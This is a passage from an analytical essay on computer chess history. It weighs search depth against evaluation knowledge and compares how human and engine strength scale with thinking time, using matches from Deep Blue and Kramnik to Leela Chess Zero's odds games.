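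Thompson's joke may have been roughly right in 1982 but wrong by 2004, because each extra ply added less strength as engines got deeper. Fritz 6 gained only 84 rating points from its twelfth ply, so by then a much smaller improvement in judgement could make up for some lost depth.

Hans Berliner's team tried to measure the trade-off between depth and knowledge in 1990 with two versions of their chess machine, Hitech and Lotech. Lotech had less chess knowledge. Each version played at depths from 4 to 9 plies, and every pair of the resulting twelve players met in 16 games, for 1,056 in total. Hitech gained an average of 195 rating points per ply and Lotech 232. We would expect Lotech to gain more if depth can partly replace knowledge. However, this was one of the experiments that Heinz judged too small, and the 37-point gap could easily be due to chance.

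Junghanns and Schaeffer argued in 1997 that either perfect knowledge or a complete search would be enough on its own, and that every practical program relies on some of each. They supported this with experiments in chess, checkers and Othello. Chess fit less neatly, because programs, including their own, had gained a steady 200 or so rating points from each extra ply.

Later work supported the idea that search and knowledge interact. In *Search Versus Knowledge Revisited Again*, Sadikov and Bratko (2007) found that the amount of knowledge in a program affects the depth at which extra plies start to bring smaller gains. This fits Guid and Bratko's finding that the decline in gains depends on the quality of the evaluation function.

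Engine programmers tested Thompson's claim more directly by removing knowledge from their engines. In the forum thread *chess knowledge vs. search depth*, C. Roberson describes taking all the positional knowledge out of an engine called Telepath, which then ran ten times faster and searched three plies deeper in the same time. Roberson later extended the test to 1,000 games, and Robert Hyatt repeated it with Crafty over 32,000. Engines rated around 2600 lost at least 600 points when their evaluation was reduced to the level of the 1980s, despite the three extra plies.

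*An attempt to measure the knowledge of engines* reports a similar result from a programmer of the engine Komodo. Cutting Komodo's evaluation down to roughly material and piece placement lowered its rating by 500 to 600 points, even though it then searched many more positions a second.

These reports are informal, but they agree, and the Crafty test was large. They are hard to reconcile with Thompson's joke if we take it literally. But they don't show that knowledge contributed more than search, because they compare a normal amount of knowledge with almost none. A programmer deciding whether to write another term needs to know how much the last tenth of an evaluation function adds, which may be very little.

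Programmers disagreed about whether search or evaluation had driven the progress. In a 2007 Hiarcs Forum post quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki, Mark Uniacke, who wrote the engine HIARCS, argued that search had contributed more than other factors to the jump in ratings. His example was null-move pruning, which he first heard of at a tournament in 1989. In 2015, Lai wrote that almost all improvements among the top engines now came from their evaluation functions. Both could be right about their own period, because null-move pruning gave engines a one-time gain of several plies.

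We can at least separate the effects of software and hardware. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,000 when limited to the computing power of a 1997 PC, and would have matched Kasparov on a PC from 1994. Stockfish 8 had both a better search and a better evaluation than the programs of the 1990s, so we can't tell from this test how much each contributed.

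### Evaluation learned from games

Up to this point, people had written the evaluation terms, even when computers helped set the weights. Lai's engine Giraffe learned its evaluation by playing against itself. Its neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers, scored each position. Training adjusted those numbers to move each position's score closer to the scores that came later in the same line. Over many games, the results came to influence the scores of earlier and earlier positions.

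The resulting evaluation function was about as good as those of the best engines, which contained thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Giraffe as a whole was much weaker than those engines and played at the level of an International Master, in the top 2.2 percent of rated tournament players.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, took the idea much further. It learned only from games against itself and used Monte Carlo tree search, which Braun's engine later used too. In 100 games against Stockfish 8, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's roughly 70 million. Critics objected that Stockfish had played with unfavourable settings, such as a fixed minute per move. In a later match of 1,000 games under more normal conditions, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

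This was strong evidence that better judgement can replace an enormous amount of search. But a network that large is slow, so there seemed to be a trade-off between good evaluation and fast search. A method from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, removed much of that conflict. It uses a small network whose inputs describe where the pieces stand. A move changes the location of only one or two pieces, so the engine updates a few sums in the first layer instead of recomputing all of it, much as it updates a position's index in the transposition table.

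Stockfish adopted this kind of network in 2020 and kept its alpha-beta search. It examined fewer positions a second than before but played better, and *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) describes the gains as large. In 2023 its developers deleted the hand-written evaluation altogether.

The early Stockfish networks learned from positions that Stockfish itself had scored with a short search. They were therefore learning to predict, in a single step, what a search of several plies would find, which makes their knowledge harder to separate from search. An engine that searches 20 plies and then applies such a network gets some of the benefit of looking further, because the extra searching was done during training instead of during the game.

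### Playing with little or no search

If a network can learn enough of what search finds, it should play well without searching. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers on 10 million games whose positions Stockfish had scored. The network rated each legal move and played the best one, without looking further ahead. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. Ratings there run higher than FIDE's, but this is still around grandmaster level. More recently, language models combined with a small search have reached grandmaster level while considering about as many moves per decision as a human grandmaster.

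Search still adds a great deal to such networks. Braun's engine was about 1,600 points stronger with 100,000 searches per move than when it simply played its network's first choice. The first tenfold increase in searches added 469 points, and the last added only 137. A post in the forum thread *The Nature Of Knowledge* estimates that making the network of the engine Leela Chess Zero ten times larger adds about 200 points when the engine doesn't look ahead. The two engines used different rating scales, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that whether more search or a larger network helps more depends on how much an engine already searches.

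How much of the engines' progress came from search and how much from evaluation is still an open question, and it may not have a single answer. Some engines lost 500 to 600 points when most of their knowledge was removed, and Braun's engine lost 1,600 when its search was removed. We can't turn these numbers into shares of the total, because search and evaluation make each other more useful. For example, a better evaluation helps the engine decide which moves to cut short, which lets it search deeper.

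These measurements also come mostly from games between engines, which are a poor way to study anti-computer play because engines rarely aim for a locked position and wait for the opponent to play without a plan. ChessBase's changes to Fritz made no measurable difference against other programs, yet Topalov noticed them over the board. Evaluation may therefore have done more to end anti-computer play than the rating gains suggest, but none of these experiments tested engines against slow human plans.

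## Why people held out longest in slow games, and how that ended

Results between people and engines depended heavily on how much time each player had. In the 1990s an engine could beat a grandmaster at five minutes a side and then, on the same computer, lose to the same grandmaster at three hours a side. Both had more time in the slow game, so the extra time seems to have helped the person more.

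### What thinking time is worth to a person

By standard estimates, people play about 500 Elo points stronger in slow games than in blitz, according to *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the Leela Chess Zero engine project's account of a November 2025 event. The estimate compares slow games at 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move with blitz at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move. Over 60 moves, each player gets 120 minutes in the slow game and 5 minutes in blitz. That is 24 times as long, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 109 points on average.

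The project measured a gap of about 600 points between blitz and slow games in which its engine started without a rook. But its blitz opponents were grandmasters from the world's top 50, while its opponents in the slow games had an average rating of 2166, so the two sets of games differed in opponents as well as time control.

In *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws*, the computer scientist and International Master Ken Regan (2018) instead rated players by the quality of their moves, as measured by strong engines, whatever the result of the game. In tournaments with 25 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, players performed on average 200 to 210 points below their level in slow games. They had about a quarter of the usual time, which is two doublings less, so each doubling was worth about 100 points, close to the 109 above. At the World Rapid Championships, which allow ten minutes less, the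 drop was 280 to 290 points.

Extra time seems to help people most when they have little of it. In Regan's figures, players lost about 80 points when their time fell from 35 minutes to 25 (counting 60 moves), which is only half a doubling. At the slow end, another International Master, Greg Shahade, estimated that players would lose only 30-odd points if their time were cut by 25 to 30 percent, and Regan thought that about right. That is roughly 70 to 85 points per doubling.

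These are averages, and Regan called his figures preliminary. Some players lose much less. When Magnus Carlsen won the 2018 world championship in a rapid playoff, Regan measured his play at 2945, plus or minus 190 points, which was above his level in the twelve slow games before it.

Players' accuracy also depends on how their time is allotted. In *Accuracy And Ratings On Chess.com*, Larry Kaufman (posting as hissha), a grandmaster who helped develop the engines Rybka and Komodo, compared the site's accuracy scores for players' moves. Players with 5 minutes per game were more accurate than players with 3, by the equivalent of about 150 points on the site's blitz scale. Players with 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move were more accurate again by a similar amount, although most of their games took less time than the 5-minute ones. Kaufman's explanation is that without the added seconds, people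 rush in case the game runs long.

### What it is worth to an engine

An engine uses extra time to search deeper. If each additional ply takes three to six times as much work, then having two hours instead of five minutes, 24 times as long, adds only two or three plies. That seldom helps an engine foresee a plan that takes 30, while a grandmaster can use the two hours to form one. People also use the time to check for simple oversights. An engine has little need to, even in blitz, because a short search already finds them.

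The gain from extra thinking time is harder to measure for an engine than for a person. In the 1980s and 1990s, engines playing against themselves gained 109 or 156 rating points per doubling of thinking time, but self-play exaggerates the gain. On a set of test positions, the engine Shredder had an estimated rating of 2464 with ten seconds a move and 2604 with two minutes, a gain of about 39 points for each of the 3.6 doublings. Solving test positions isn't the same as beating grandmasters, so the true gain could be far from either estimate.

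Suppose an engine gains 60 points per doubling of computer speed and is exactly as strong as a grandmaster in blitz. Moving to a slow game adds 500 points to the grandmaster's strength and 275 to the engine's. The engine is now 225 points behind and can expect to score about 21 percent. To catch up through speed alone, it needs a computer about 13 times as fast, which is nearly four doublings.

The answer depends a great deal on the assumed 60 points:

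| Engine's gain per doubling | Engine's gain from blitz to slow | Points behind in slow games | Doublings needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 183 | 317 | 7.9 |
| 60 | 275 | 225 | 3.7 |
| 80 | 367 | 133 | 1.7 |
| 109 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

If engines had gained as much from extra time as people did, they would have caught up at every speed at once.

We can only roughly compare this with what happened. In 1994 a program called Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of a rapid tournament, then lost to Viswanathan Anand in the next round. By 1998 a program on a PC was clearly beating Anand at blitz. Commercial programs drew slow matches with the strongest players in 2002 and 2003 and won them from 2004. Programs therefore overtook the best players in slow games somewhere between four and ten years after they did in fast games, and a middling guess is seven.

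If computers doubled in speed every 18 months to two years, an engine gaining 60 points per doubling would need 5.6 to 7.5 years to make up 225 points from faster hardware alone, which seems to fit the record well. But if better software added as many points as better hardware, the wait falls to three or four years, which is shorter than the middle estimate. At 40 points per doubling, with the same help from software, the wait is six to eight years. So if software and hardware contributed equally, which nobody knows, the record fits an engine gain nearer to 40 points per doubling than to 60.

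Deep Blue's result also suggests that 60 points per doubling is too high, at least for that kind of machine. Deep Blue examined roughly 360 to 900 times as many positions a second as a PC program of early 1997. That is 8.5 to 10 doublings, or more than 500 points at 60 points each. If PC programs were then about level with Kasparov at blitz and 225 points behind him in slow games, Deep Blue should have scored about 85 percent against him, but it scored 58 percent. It fell short partly because its many chips duplicated some of each other's work, and a six-game match is also a small sample.

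### Anand against Rebel

The cleanest comparison between fast and slow games comes from July 1998, when Anand, then ranked second in the world, played eight games against Rebel 10 on the Italian island of Ischia. The player, program and computer stayed the same for three days while the time limits changed. Rebel, a Dutch program by Ed Schröder, ran on a PC from the chipmaker AMD, which sponsored it and, according to Rebel's website, supplied its fastest machine.

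Rebel won the first three blitz games, and Anand won the fourth in 33 moves. The next two games gave each side 15 minutes, and Rediff's *Speedy rebel blitzes Anand* (1998) reports that Anand lost one of them on time after 28 moves. In the other he was a pawn ahead with a good position, but he ran short of time and had to settle for a draw by repeating moves.

Anand did better in the slow games, which allowed two hours for the first 40 moves and another hour after that. He drew the first, although an International Master who analysed it thought Rebel had winning chances at one point. In the second, Rebel gave up two minor pieces for a rook and three pawns, which put it two points ahead by Shannon's piece values. But Anand's two bishops worked well together, he pushed pawns down the b-file and the d-file, and Schröder resigned for Rebel on move 38. Rediff's *Vishy pips Rebel in classic chess*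 (1998) attributed the loss to the program's habit of preferring material and ignoring a build-up of pawns as the endgame approached, an evaluation error that more search would not easily correct.

In the illustration, people gain 109 points each time their thinking time doubles and engines gain 60, so Rebel's score should fall from its blitz level as the games get longer. A score of 75 percent means a lead of 191 points.

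| Time for each player | Result (Rebel–Anand) | Rebel's score | Prediction from the blitz games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes plus 5 seconds a move | 3–1 | 75% | |
| 15 minutes | 1½–½ | 75% | 72% |
| 2 hours for 40 moves, then 1 hour | ½–1½ | 25% | 48% |

The slow result went in the predicted direction and was worse for Rebel than predicted, but two games are too few to distinguish a score of 25 percent from 48 percent. Anand's form against computers also varied. A newspaper extract in Rebel's *Press releases* mentions that he had recently beaten Fritz 1½–½ in Frankfurt.

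AMD announced that its PC had trounced Anand, the world's second-best player, 5–3. The total was correct, but six of the eight games were fast ones, and Anand won the part played at normal tournament time limits.

### Engines work their way up the rankings

Rebel's slow games against Anand came after a decade in which engines had overtaken ordinary tournament players, then masters, and then some grandmasters.

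In November 1988, Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen and became the first computer to defeat a grandmaster in a tournament. The best players were still far ahead. In April 1989, twelve Dutch masters beat twelve of the strongest programs 8½–3½ in Hilversum. That October, Kasparov won both games of a short match with Deep Thought, and the former champion Anatoly Karpov beat it the following February.

The Aegon tournaments in The Hague give the longest series of results. The Dutch Computer Chess Federation held one every year from 1986 to 1997. Each had equal numbers of people and computers, and every game was between a person and a computer. The table shows selected years.

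| Year | Players on each side | People's points | Computers' points | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 11 | 41½ | 35½ | 54% |
| 1988 | 16 | 53 | 43 | 55% |
| 1991 | 20 | 74 | 46 | 62% |
| 1992 | 24 | 84 | 60 | 58% |
| 1994 | 38 | 114 | 114 | 50% |
| 1995 | 48 | 132 | 155 | 46% |
| 1996 | 50 | 137½ | 162½ | 46% |
| 1997 | 50 | 148½ | 151½ | 50% |

People took 58 percent of the points from 1986 to 1992 and 48 percent from 1994 to 1997. The programs improved faster than these figures suggest, because the human field also got stronger. The early events drew mostly local players and specialists in anti-computer play, and masters and grandmasters joined later.

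People still had the best individual scores. Yasser Seirawan won all six of his games in 1996, though the computers won the event overall. Yona Kosashvili also won all six in 1997, within a few weeks of Kasparov's loss to Deep Blue, while the best program that year scored 4½ out of 6. In the Harvard Cup, where small teams of mostly American grandmasters played a similar number of programs, the people won all six events between 1989 and 1995, but their share of the points fell from 84 percent in the first to 65 percent in the last.

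### The slow matches from 1996 to 2006

From 1996 the leading players themselves began to meet engines in slow games. The table gives the main events, with the people's results first.

| Event | People's score | Engine's score | People's wins | Draws | Engine's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov v Deep Blue, 1996 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Kasparov v Deep Blue, 1997 | 2½ | 3½ | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Nine grandmasters v Deep Junior, Dortmund 2000 | 4½ | 4½ | 2 | 5 | 2 |
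| Kramnik v Deep Fritz, 2002 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Kasparov v Deep Junior, early 2003 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Kasparov v X3D Fritz, late 2003 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Three players v three engines, Bilbao 2004 | 3½ | 8½ | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Adams v Hydra, 2005 | ½ | 5½ | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Three players v three engines, Bilbao 2005 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Kramnik v Deep Fritz, 2006 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

People scored 20 points in 39 games up to the end of 2003, and 10 points in 36 games after that. The later score corresponds to a rating about 165 points below the engines. People's wins fell from 26 percent of games to 6 percent and their losses rose from 23 percent to 50 percent, while draws fell only from 51 percent to 44 percent.

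Kasparov lost the first game of the 1996 match, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer in a slow game. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997), he treated the loss as a warning, and he won the match by exploiting the program's weaknesses.

Deep Blue was a special machine that IBM took apart after the 1997 match, so its victory did not show how well programs on ordinary computers would do. A test came in 2000, when Deep Junior played in an elite tournament in Dortmund. It beat Robert Hübner and Péter Lékó, lost to Vladimir Kramnik and Jeroen Piket, and drew with the other five, for an even score against opponents whose ratings averaged about 2700.

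Hydra was the successor to Deep Blue in design, combining ordinary processors with chips that its team had programmed for chess. It examined about 150 million positions a second, close to Deep Blue's speed. But it used null-move pruning, which Deep Blue's designers had rejected, and searched about 18 plies deep on average, compared with Deep Blue's 12. In June 2005 it played six games in London against Michael Adams, the top British player and seventh in the world. Adams drew the second game and lost the other five, although Hydra used only half of its 64 processors.

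Hardware mattered less than one might expect. At Bilbao in 2004, Fritz ran on a notebook computer and Hydra on a machine with 16 processors, and each scored 3½ out of 4. The only person to win a game there was Sergey Karjakin, the youngest and lowest-rated of the three human players, who beat Deep Junior.

### How Kramnik won twice in Bahrain

Kramnik's match with Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002, known as Brains in Bahrain, is the best example of anti-computer play against a strong commercial program. Kramnik had taken the world title from Kasparov in 2000. Fritz had qualified by beating Junior. It lost the first five games of their 24-game match, recovered to tie it, and won the playoff. In Bahrain it ran on eight processors.

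The rules helped Kramnik. The programmers had to stop changing Fritz some time before the match, and Kramnik received a copy to practise against for several months. If a game went past move 56, he could also pause it and analyse the position overnight with his own copy of Fritz.

After drawing game 1, Kramnik won games 2 and 3 by playing conservatively for long-term advantages that Fritz's search could not reach. Kasparov won his third game against X3D Fritz in much the same way a year later.

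Anti-computer play was easier for people who could practise against the same version of the program they would face. A program that nobody is allowed to change will keep evaluating the same kinds of position wrongly, so a player who finds one at home can steer for it in the match. This doesn't work against human opponents, since a grandmaster who loses a certain kind of endgame in game 2 will avoid it in game 3.

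Game 4 was a draw, and Kramnik then led 3–1 with four to play. He lost game 5 after a severe blunder. In game 6 he had the better position but abandoned anti-computer play and sacrificed a piece for an attack on the king, the kind of fight in which engines are strongest. Fritz found the defence, and Kramnik resigned. Later analysis indicated that the position he resigned was probably a draw. Kasparov had done the same in game 2 against Deep Blue. The last two games were draws.

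Kramnik won two games with anti-computer play and arguably got a good position from it in a third. He lost two games through his own decisions, but most commentators still thought he was the stronger player.

### Was Ponomariov's win the last?

On 21 November 2005, at the second Bilbao event, the former FIDE world champion Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz with the white pieces. Accounts of computer chess often call this the last win by a person against a top engine under normal tournament conditions.

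The known record supports the claim. The engines won two of the event's remaining eight games and drew the other six. Kramnik won none of his six games in 2006. Hydra never lost to an unaided person in a game over the board. Vadim Milov, ranked 28th in the world, played two even games against the engine Rybka in 2008, drawing one and losing the other. Pocket Fritz did not lose a game in its ten-game tournaments in 2008 and 2009, although its opponents were much weaker.

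The claim as worded excludes several other wins. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, beat an older version of Hydra in a six-month match, but he could consult other programs. Several players also beat engines in odds games. Neither kind of win shows what a person could do alone on equal terms.

The date of the last known human win also depends on how often people played engines. Kramnik's 2006 match was the last major one, and leading players hardly ever met engines on equal terms in slow games after that. Monty Newborn, a computer scientist who had written about and organised computer chess for decades, said after the match that he did not know what another one could teach: "The science is done." If grandmasters had kept playing engines for another five years, someone might well have won a game.

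Still, people won none of the 14 slow games between Ponomariov's win and the end of Kramnik's match, which is enough to show a real change. If they had still been winning 26 percent of their games, as they did up to 2003, the chance of going 14 games without a win would have been under 2 percent. At the later win rate of 6 percent, it would have been about 45 percent.

### What else could explain the results

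The three matches of 2002 and 2003 were tied, but with only 18 games and so many draws, either people or engines could have been about 110 Elo points stronger by then.

The human players also changed. Kasparov and Kramnik played nearly all the match games up to 2003, while the Bilbao teams included a teenager rated 2576. Adams was stronger than that, but critics said he had prepared less than Kasparov and Kramnik. Some of the drop from 51 percent to 28 percent therefore reflects weaker or less prepared human players, and we can't separate this effect from the improvement in the engines.

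Conditions differed from match to match. In 1997 Kasparov had no access to Deep Blue's recent games, while IBM's team could study hundreds of his and adjust the machine between games. In 2002 Kramnik had months with a frozen program and could adjourn. Under the same rules, the two results would probably have been closer, and perhaps the human would have won one match and lost the other.

Kramnik kept some of these advantages in 2006. He received Deep Fritz about six weeks before the match, and its makers could change little except its opening book. He could see the program's screen while it was playing stored opening moves. The organisers also limited the program to five-piece endgame tables, which hold perfect play for positions with few pieces, although six-piece tables existed. He still won no games, so preparation alone can't explain his two wins in 2002.

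Only the human player got tired. Kasparov gave tiredness as one reason for his quick loss in the last game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue. In the last game against Deep Junior in 2003, with the match level, he offered a draw from a decent position and said afterwards that he had been afraid of blundering. Later that year, after drawing a match with X3D Fritz, he complained that he had outplayed the program overall but that "one mistake lost the game."

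### Two matches by the same champion

The strongest evidence about how anti-computer play ended comes from comparing Kramnik's two matches with Fritz, four years apart.

In Bonn in 2006, Kramnik steered each of the first five games into slow, positional play, as he had in Bahrain. Game 1 was a 47-move draw in which several commentators thought he had missed a win. In game 2 the position was level when he overlooked that Fritz threatened checkmate on the next move, and he lost at once. Susan Polgar, a former women's world champion, called it the "blunder of the century". Games 3, 4 and 5 were draws. Needing a win to level the match, he chose the sharper Sicilian Defence in game 6, and Fritz beat him easily.

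| | 2002 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Kramnik's wins | 2 | 0 |
| Draws | 4 | 4 |
| Kramnik's losses | 2 | 2 |
| Fritz's speed and depth | Eight processors | 8 million positions a second, 17–18 plies |

Kramnik lost two games in each of his matches against Fritz, one to a plain blunder and one after switching to a sharp attack. He won games in the first match but none in the second. Between the matches, ChessBase had programmed Fritz to put its pieces on useful squares in quiet positions, and faster processors had deepened its search.

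Blunders decided the 2006 match only because the human player had no wins to offset them. Suppose a grandmaster makes a losing blunder once every 200 moves, an invented but plausible rate. The chance of at least one is 18 percent in a 40-move game and 70 percent over a six-game match. An engine avoids such blunders because even a short search finds them. The grandmaster will therefore lose a game in most matches and must win another to stay level. Anti-computer play supplied those wins in 2002. By 2006 it could still lead to a safe position and a long game, but it no longer produced wins.

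Single slips explain Kramnik's defeat better than they explain the others. If he had won game 1 and seen the checkmate in game 2, he would have led 3–2 before the last game and had no reason to play the Sicilian. Two better moves could therefore have changed the result of the match. They would not have saved Adams, who lost five of his six games, or the teams at Bilbao, which lost 11 of their 24. By then, engines were stronger than players who had not prepared as Kramnik had, in slow games as well as fast ones. With months of preparation, a champion could still hold Fritz to a draw most of the time.

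## Where people can still beat or hold engines

Leading grandmasters stopped playing engines on equal terms soon after Kramnik's 2006 match, so match results don't show how large the gap is now. Ratings don't help much either, because the human and engine scales don't match. *PAWN* (2026) reports a rating of 3692 for Stockfish 18 and a human record of 2882. We can still look at the kinds of position that engines misjudge and at games in which the engine starts without some of its pieces.

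### Fortresses

The physicist Roger Penrose published this position in 2017. It is White's turn.

| | King | Queen | Rooks | Bishops | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | e2 | | | | a2, b3, c4, c6 |
| Black | a6 | a5 | a4, b5 | e5, f4, g3 | a3, b4, c5, b6, a7 |

By Shannon's piece values, Black leads by 33 points to 4. The position is still a draw, because White has a fortress:

1. Black's queen and rooks have no moves, since Black's own pieces and pawns surround them. The pawns are stuck too, and the king can't step out to b7 because White's c6 pawn guards that square. Only the bishops can move.
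2. All three bishops stand on dark squares, and a bishop never changes colour. White's king and pawns all stand on light squares, so the bishops can't attack anything.
3. White moves the king diagonally from one light square to another for as long as necessary. White only has to resist taking a rook, which would let Black's other pieces out.

A person can see in a minute or two that this fortress holds, without calculating any particular line. The draw for 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move is 100 plies away, so an engine searching 30 plies doesn't reach it and finds Black 29 points ahead at the end of nearly every line. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes the same behaviour in another fortress, where Stockfish scores the position as winning until the 50-move draw comes within its search.

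Current engines handle fortresses unevenly. *Diversifying AI* (2023) lists many variations on Penrose's position and gives Stockfish's scores for them. Stockfish recognised some as draws. One of these results was surprising given its earlier scores, because Black's material lead hadn't changed.

Fortresses also turn up in real games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game between two engines in which Leela Chess Zero, defending a lost position, built a fortress and drew. Stockfish scored one position from that game at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3, normally a near-certain win, for more than 100 moves. A large neural network of the kind used in language models evaluated the same position more accurately without any search, putting the chance of a draw at 76 percent and strongly favoring the only move that held.

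A commenter on the Stockfish essay gave a plausible reason why the developers haven't fixed the engine's handling of fortresses. Every change has to pass testing in games between versions of Stockfish, and fortresses are too rare to justify the added complexity of code that detects them. According to the essay, Leela Chess Zero is no better on such positions, so the network's success with one fortress shouldn't be taken as a general solution.

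A fortress can get a person at most a draw against an engine, and an engine with a large lead usually has many ways to win that don't allow a fortress.

### Nakamura's blitz win over Rybka

An engine that wrongly evaluates its position as winning can lose a game it could have drawn. In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played Black against Rybka, then the strongest engine, in an online blitz game with three minutes for each side and no added time. Nakamura gave up material to reach a completely locked position and then moved his pieces back and forth. Rybka could not make progress, but its extra material gave it a good score, so it would play almost any move to avoid a draw. When the 50-move draw came close, Rybka pushed a pawn to prevent it. That opened the position in Nakamura's favour, and he won after 271 moves.

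This is an exception to the pattern of the 1990s, when people did best with hours to think. Nakamura had on average two thirds of a second per move, which was enough because there was nothing to calculate. On a chess server, a player can also enter the next move before the opponent replies. Rybka had just as little time, and a deeper search would have reached the same locked position a few plies later.

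The win against Rybka depended on a mistake in how the engine valued a draw, which programmers can correct without adding any knowledge of locked positions. Against an engine that accepts the draw, a person gets half a point instead of a full one.

### Odds games as a measure of the gap

In an odds game, the stronger side starts without one or more pieces or pawns. The handicap needed to make a match even roughly measures the gap between engines and people, and it has grown quickly.

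In 2008 a small handicap in six of eight games was enough for Vadim Milov to beat Rybka 4½–3½. He scored 1½–½ in two games with an extra pawn, 2½–1½ in four games with a rook for a knight or bishop, and ½–1½ in two even games. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, playing with an extra knight, beat Komodo 5–1 in a rapid match.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) then became the main engine for odds games. In March 2024 it lost a knight-odds match to the Czech grandmaster David Navara, who won six games, drew two and lost two. The project then trained a network for odds play. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that this network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman 15–3 at knight odds in an unofficial rapid match. Komodo's successor had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in its three knight-odds matches with grandmasters.

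The table gives the main results since then, with two earlier ones for comparison.

| Date | Opponent | Leela starts without | Time control (minutes + seconds a move) | Person's score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Navara | a knight | 3+2 and slower | 7–3 | 70% |
| 2024 | Lenderman | a knight | 15+10 | 3–15 | 17% |
| December 2024 | Liang | a knight | 3+2 | 2–8 | 20% |
| December 2024 | Liang | a knight | slower games | 2½–1½ | 63% |
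| January 2025 | Benjamin | a knight | 60+30 | 4½–3½ | 56% |
| January 2025 | Caruana | a knight | 3+2 | ½–8½ | 6% |
| May 2025 | Nakamura | a knight | 3+2 | 2–14 | 13% |
| Mid-2025 | Nakamura | a rook | 3+2 | 4½–9½ | 32% |
| November 2025 | Jerusalem players | a rook | 90+30 | 9–22 | 29% |
| March 2026 | Xiong | its queen, for a knight | 3+1 | 20–14 | 59% |

The American grandmaster Awonder Liang was rated 2687 and ranked 42nd in the world when he played Leela in December 2024. *Leela vs GM Awonder Liang* (Marcogio9, 2024) announced a match at 10+5, with the option of changing the time control after each pair of games. Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six, according to *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025). He lost six and drew four of the ten games at 3+2, but won one and drew three of the four slower games.

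Liang and Navara had almost the same rating, so their results give a rough estimate of Leela's progress. At 3+2, Navara had scored 4½ out of 6, and nine months later Liang scored 2 out of 10. By the Elo formula, that is an improvement of about 430 points for Leela. With so few games, the true figure could easily be 200 points higher or lower, but Leela had clearly become stronger. Jorden van Foreest and Anish Giri, both in the world's top 50, also lost heavily at knight odds soon afterwards. *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (2024) counts 27 wins for Leela, 11 draws and no losses at 3+2, including Liang's games.

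Joel Benjamin, a former US champion who was IBM's grandmaster consultant for Deep Blue's 1997 match, was rated 2473 in January 2025. He played Leela eight times with knight odds at 60+30, a little faster than the two hours otherwise meant by "slow" here. Leela searched only 20,000 positions a move and replied in about a second. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes the result from a post by Larry Kaufman, who runs Leela's odds games. Benjamin won the first two games, Leela won one, and five were draws, including the last, which Leela saved from a lost endgame. After the first day the team raised the limit to 30,000 positions, and Leela scored 3–2 from then on. Kaufman said the improvement could be a coincidence.

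Much stronger players did much worse in fast games. The day after Benjamin's match ended, Fabiano Caruana, second in the world rankings, lost 8½–½ to Leela at 3+2. Nakamura lost 14–2 in May, which was a good result compared with those of other top-50 players. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Guier, 2025) quotes Kaufman's count that they scored only 4 percent in 80 games against the same version.

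Nakamura then played Leela, which started without a rook, also at 3+2, and expected the larger handicap to matter more than it did. He won two games, drew five and lost seven, although he had the first move in eight of the 14 (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He had earlier drawn a match against Leela without its queen, at an even faster speed. A rook is normally worth two pawns more than a knight, but Kaufman thinks those values apply to endgames. He estimates that at the start of the game a missing knight is about three times the handicap of a missing f-pawn, and a missing rook four times.

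### The Jerusalem games

The best evidence from slow games comes from Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, where Leela Chess Zero played 19 tournament players at 90+30. Prize money encouraged them to play seriously, and they played in one room, which made cheating difficult. They used real boards and entered their moves online. Leela played at blitz speed on home computers, one of which ran up to twelve games at once.

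In 31 of the 38 games, Leela started without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players averaging 2166, which corresponds to a rating of 2321. Against the titled players among them, it won 9, drew 5 and lost 3, which corresponds to 2417. Both figures may be too low, because most of the players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings. Leela also won both games it started without one knight, including one against the strongest player there, an International Master rated 2463. Without either knight, it won only one game, drew three and lost one.

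The five players who won at rook odds all had accuracy scores of at least 97 percent in their wins, as measured by the website Lichess, while some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. The winners mostly simplified into a winning endgame. The other players made mistakes in complicated positions that a master could usually have solved with enough time.

The project estimated a 600-point gap between blitz and slow play by comparing Leela's rating of 2321 in slow games in Jerusalem with its 2909 in blitz without a rook, where it had scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses. The knight-odds results give a rough second estimate of about 500 points, based on only 18 games and two players. Liang's 20 percent score at 3+2 puts Leela at about 2930, and Benjamin's 56 percent at 60+30 puts it at about 2430.

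The project now estimates that a slow match would be even for a player rated about 2400 at rook odds, or 2600 at knight odds. Kaufman recalled in 2025 that a decade earlier, engines could barely give a knight to players rated around 2100 in slow games. If the 2600 estimate is right, a player rated 2800 should score about 76 percent with an extra knight in slow games. So far, the very best players have tried knight odds only in fast games.

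### The 2026 challenge

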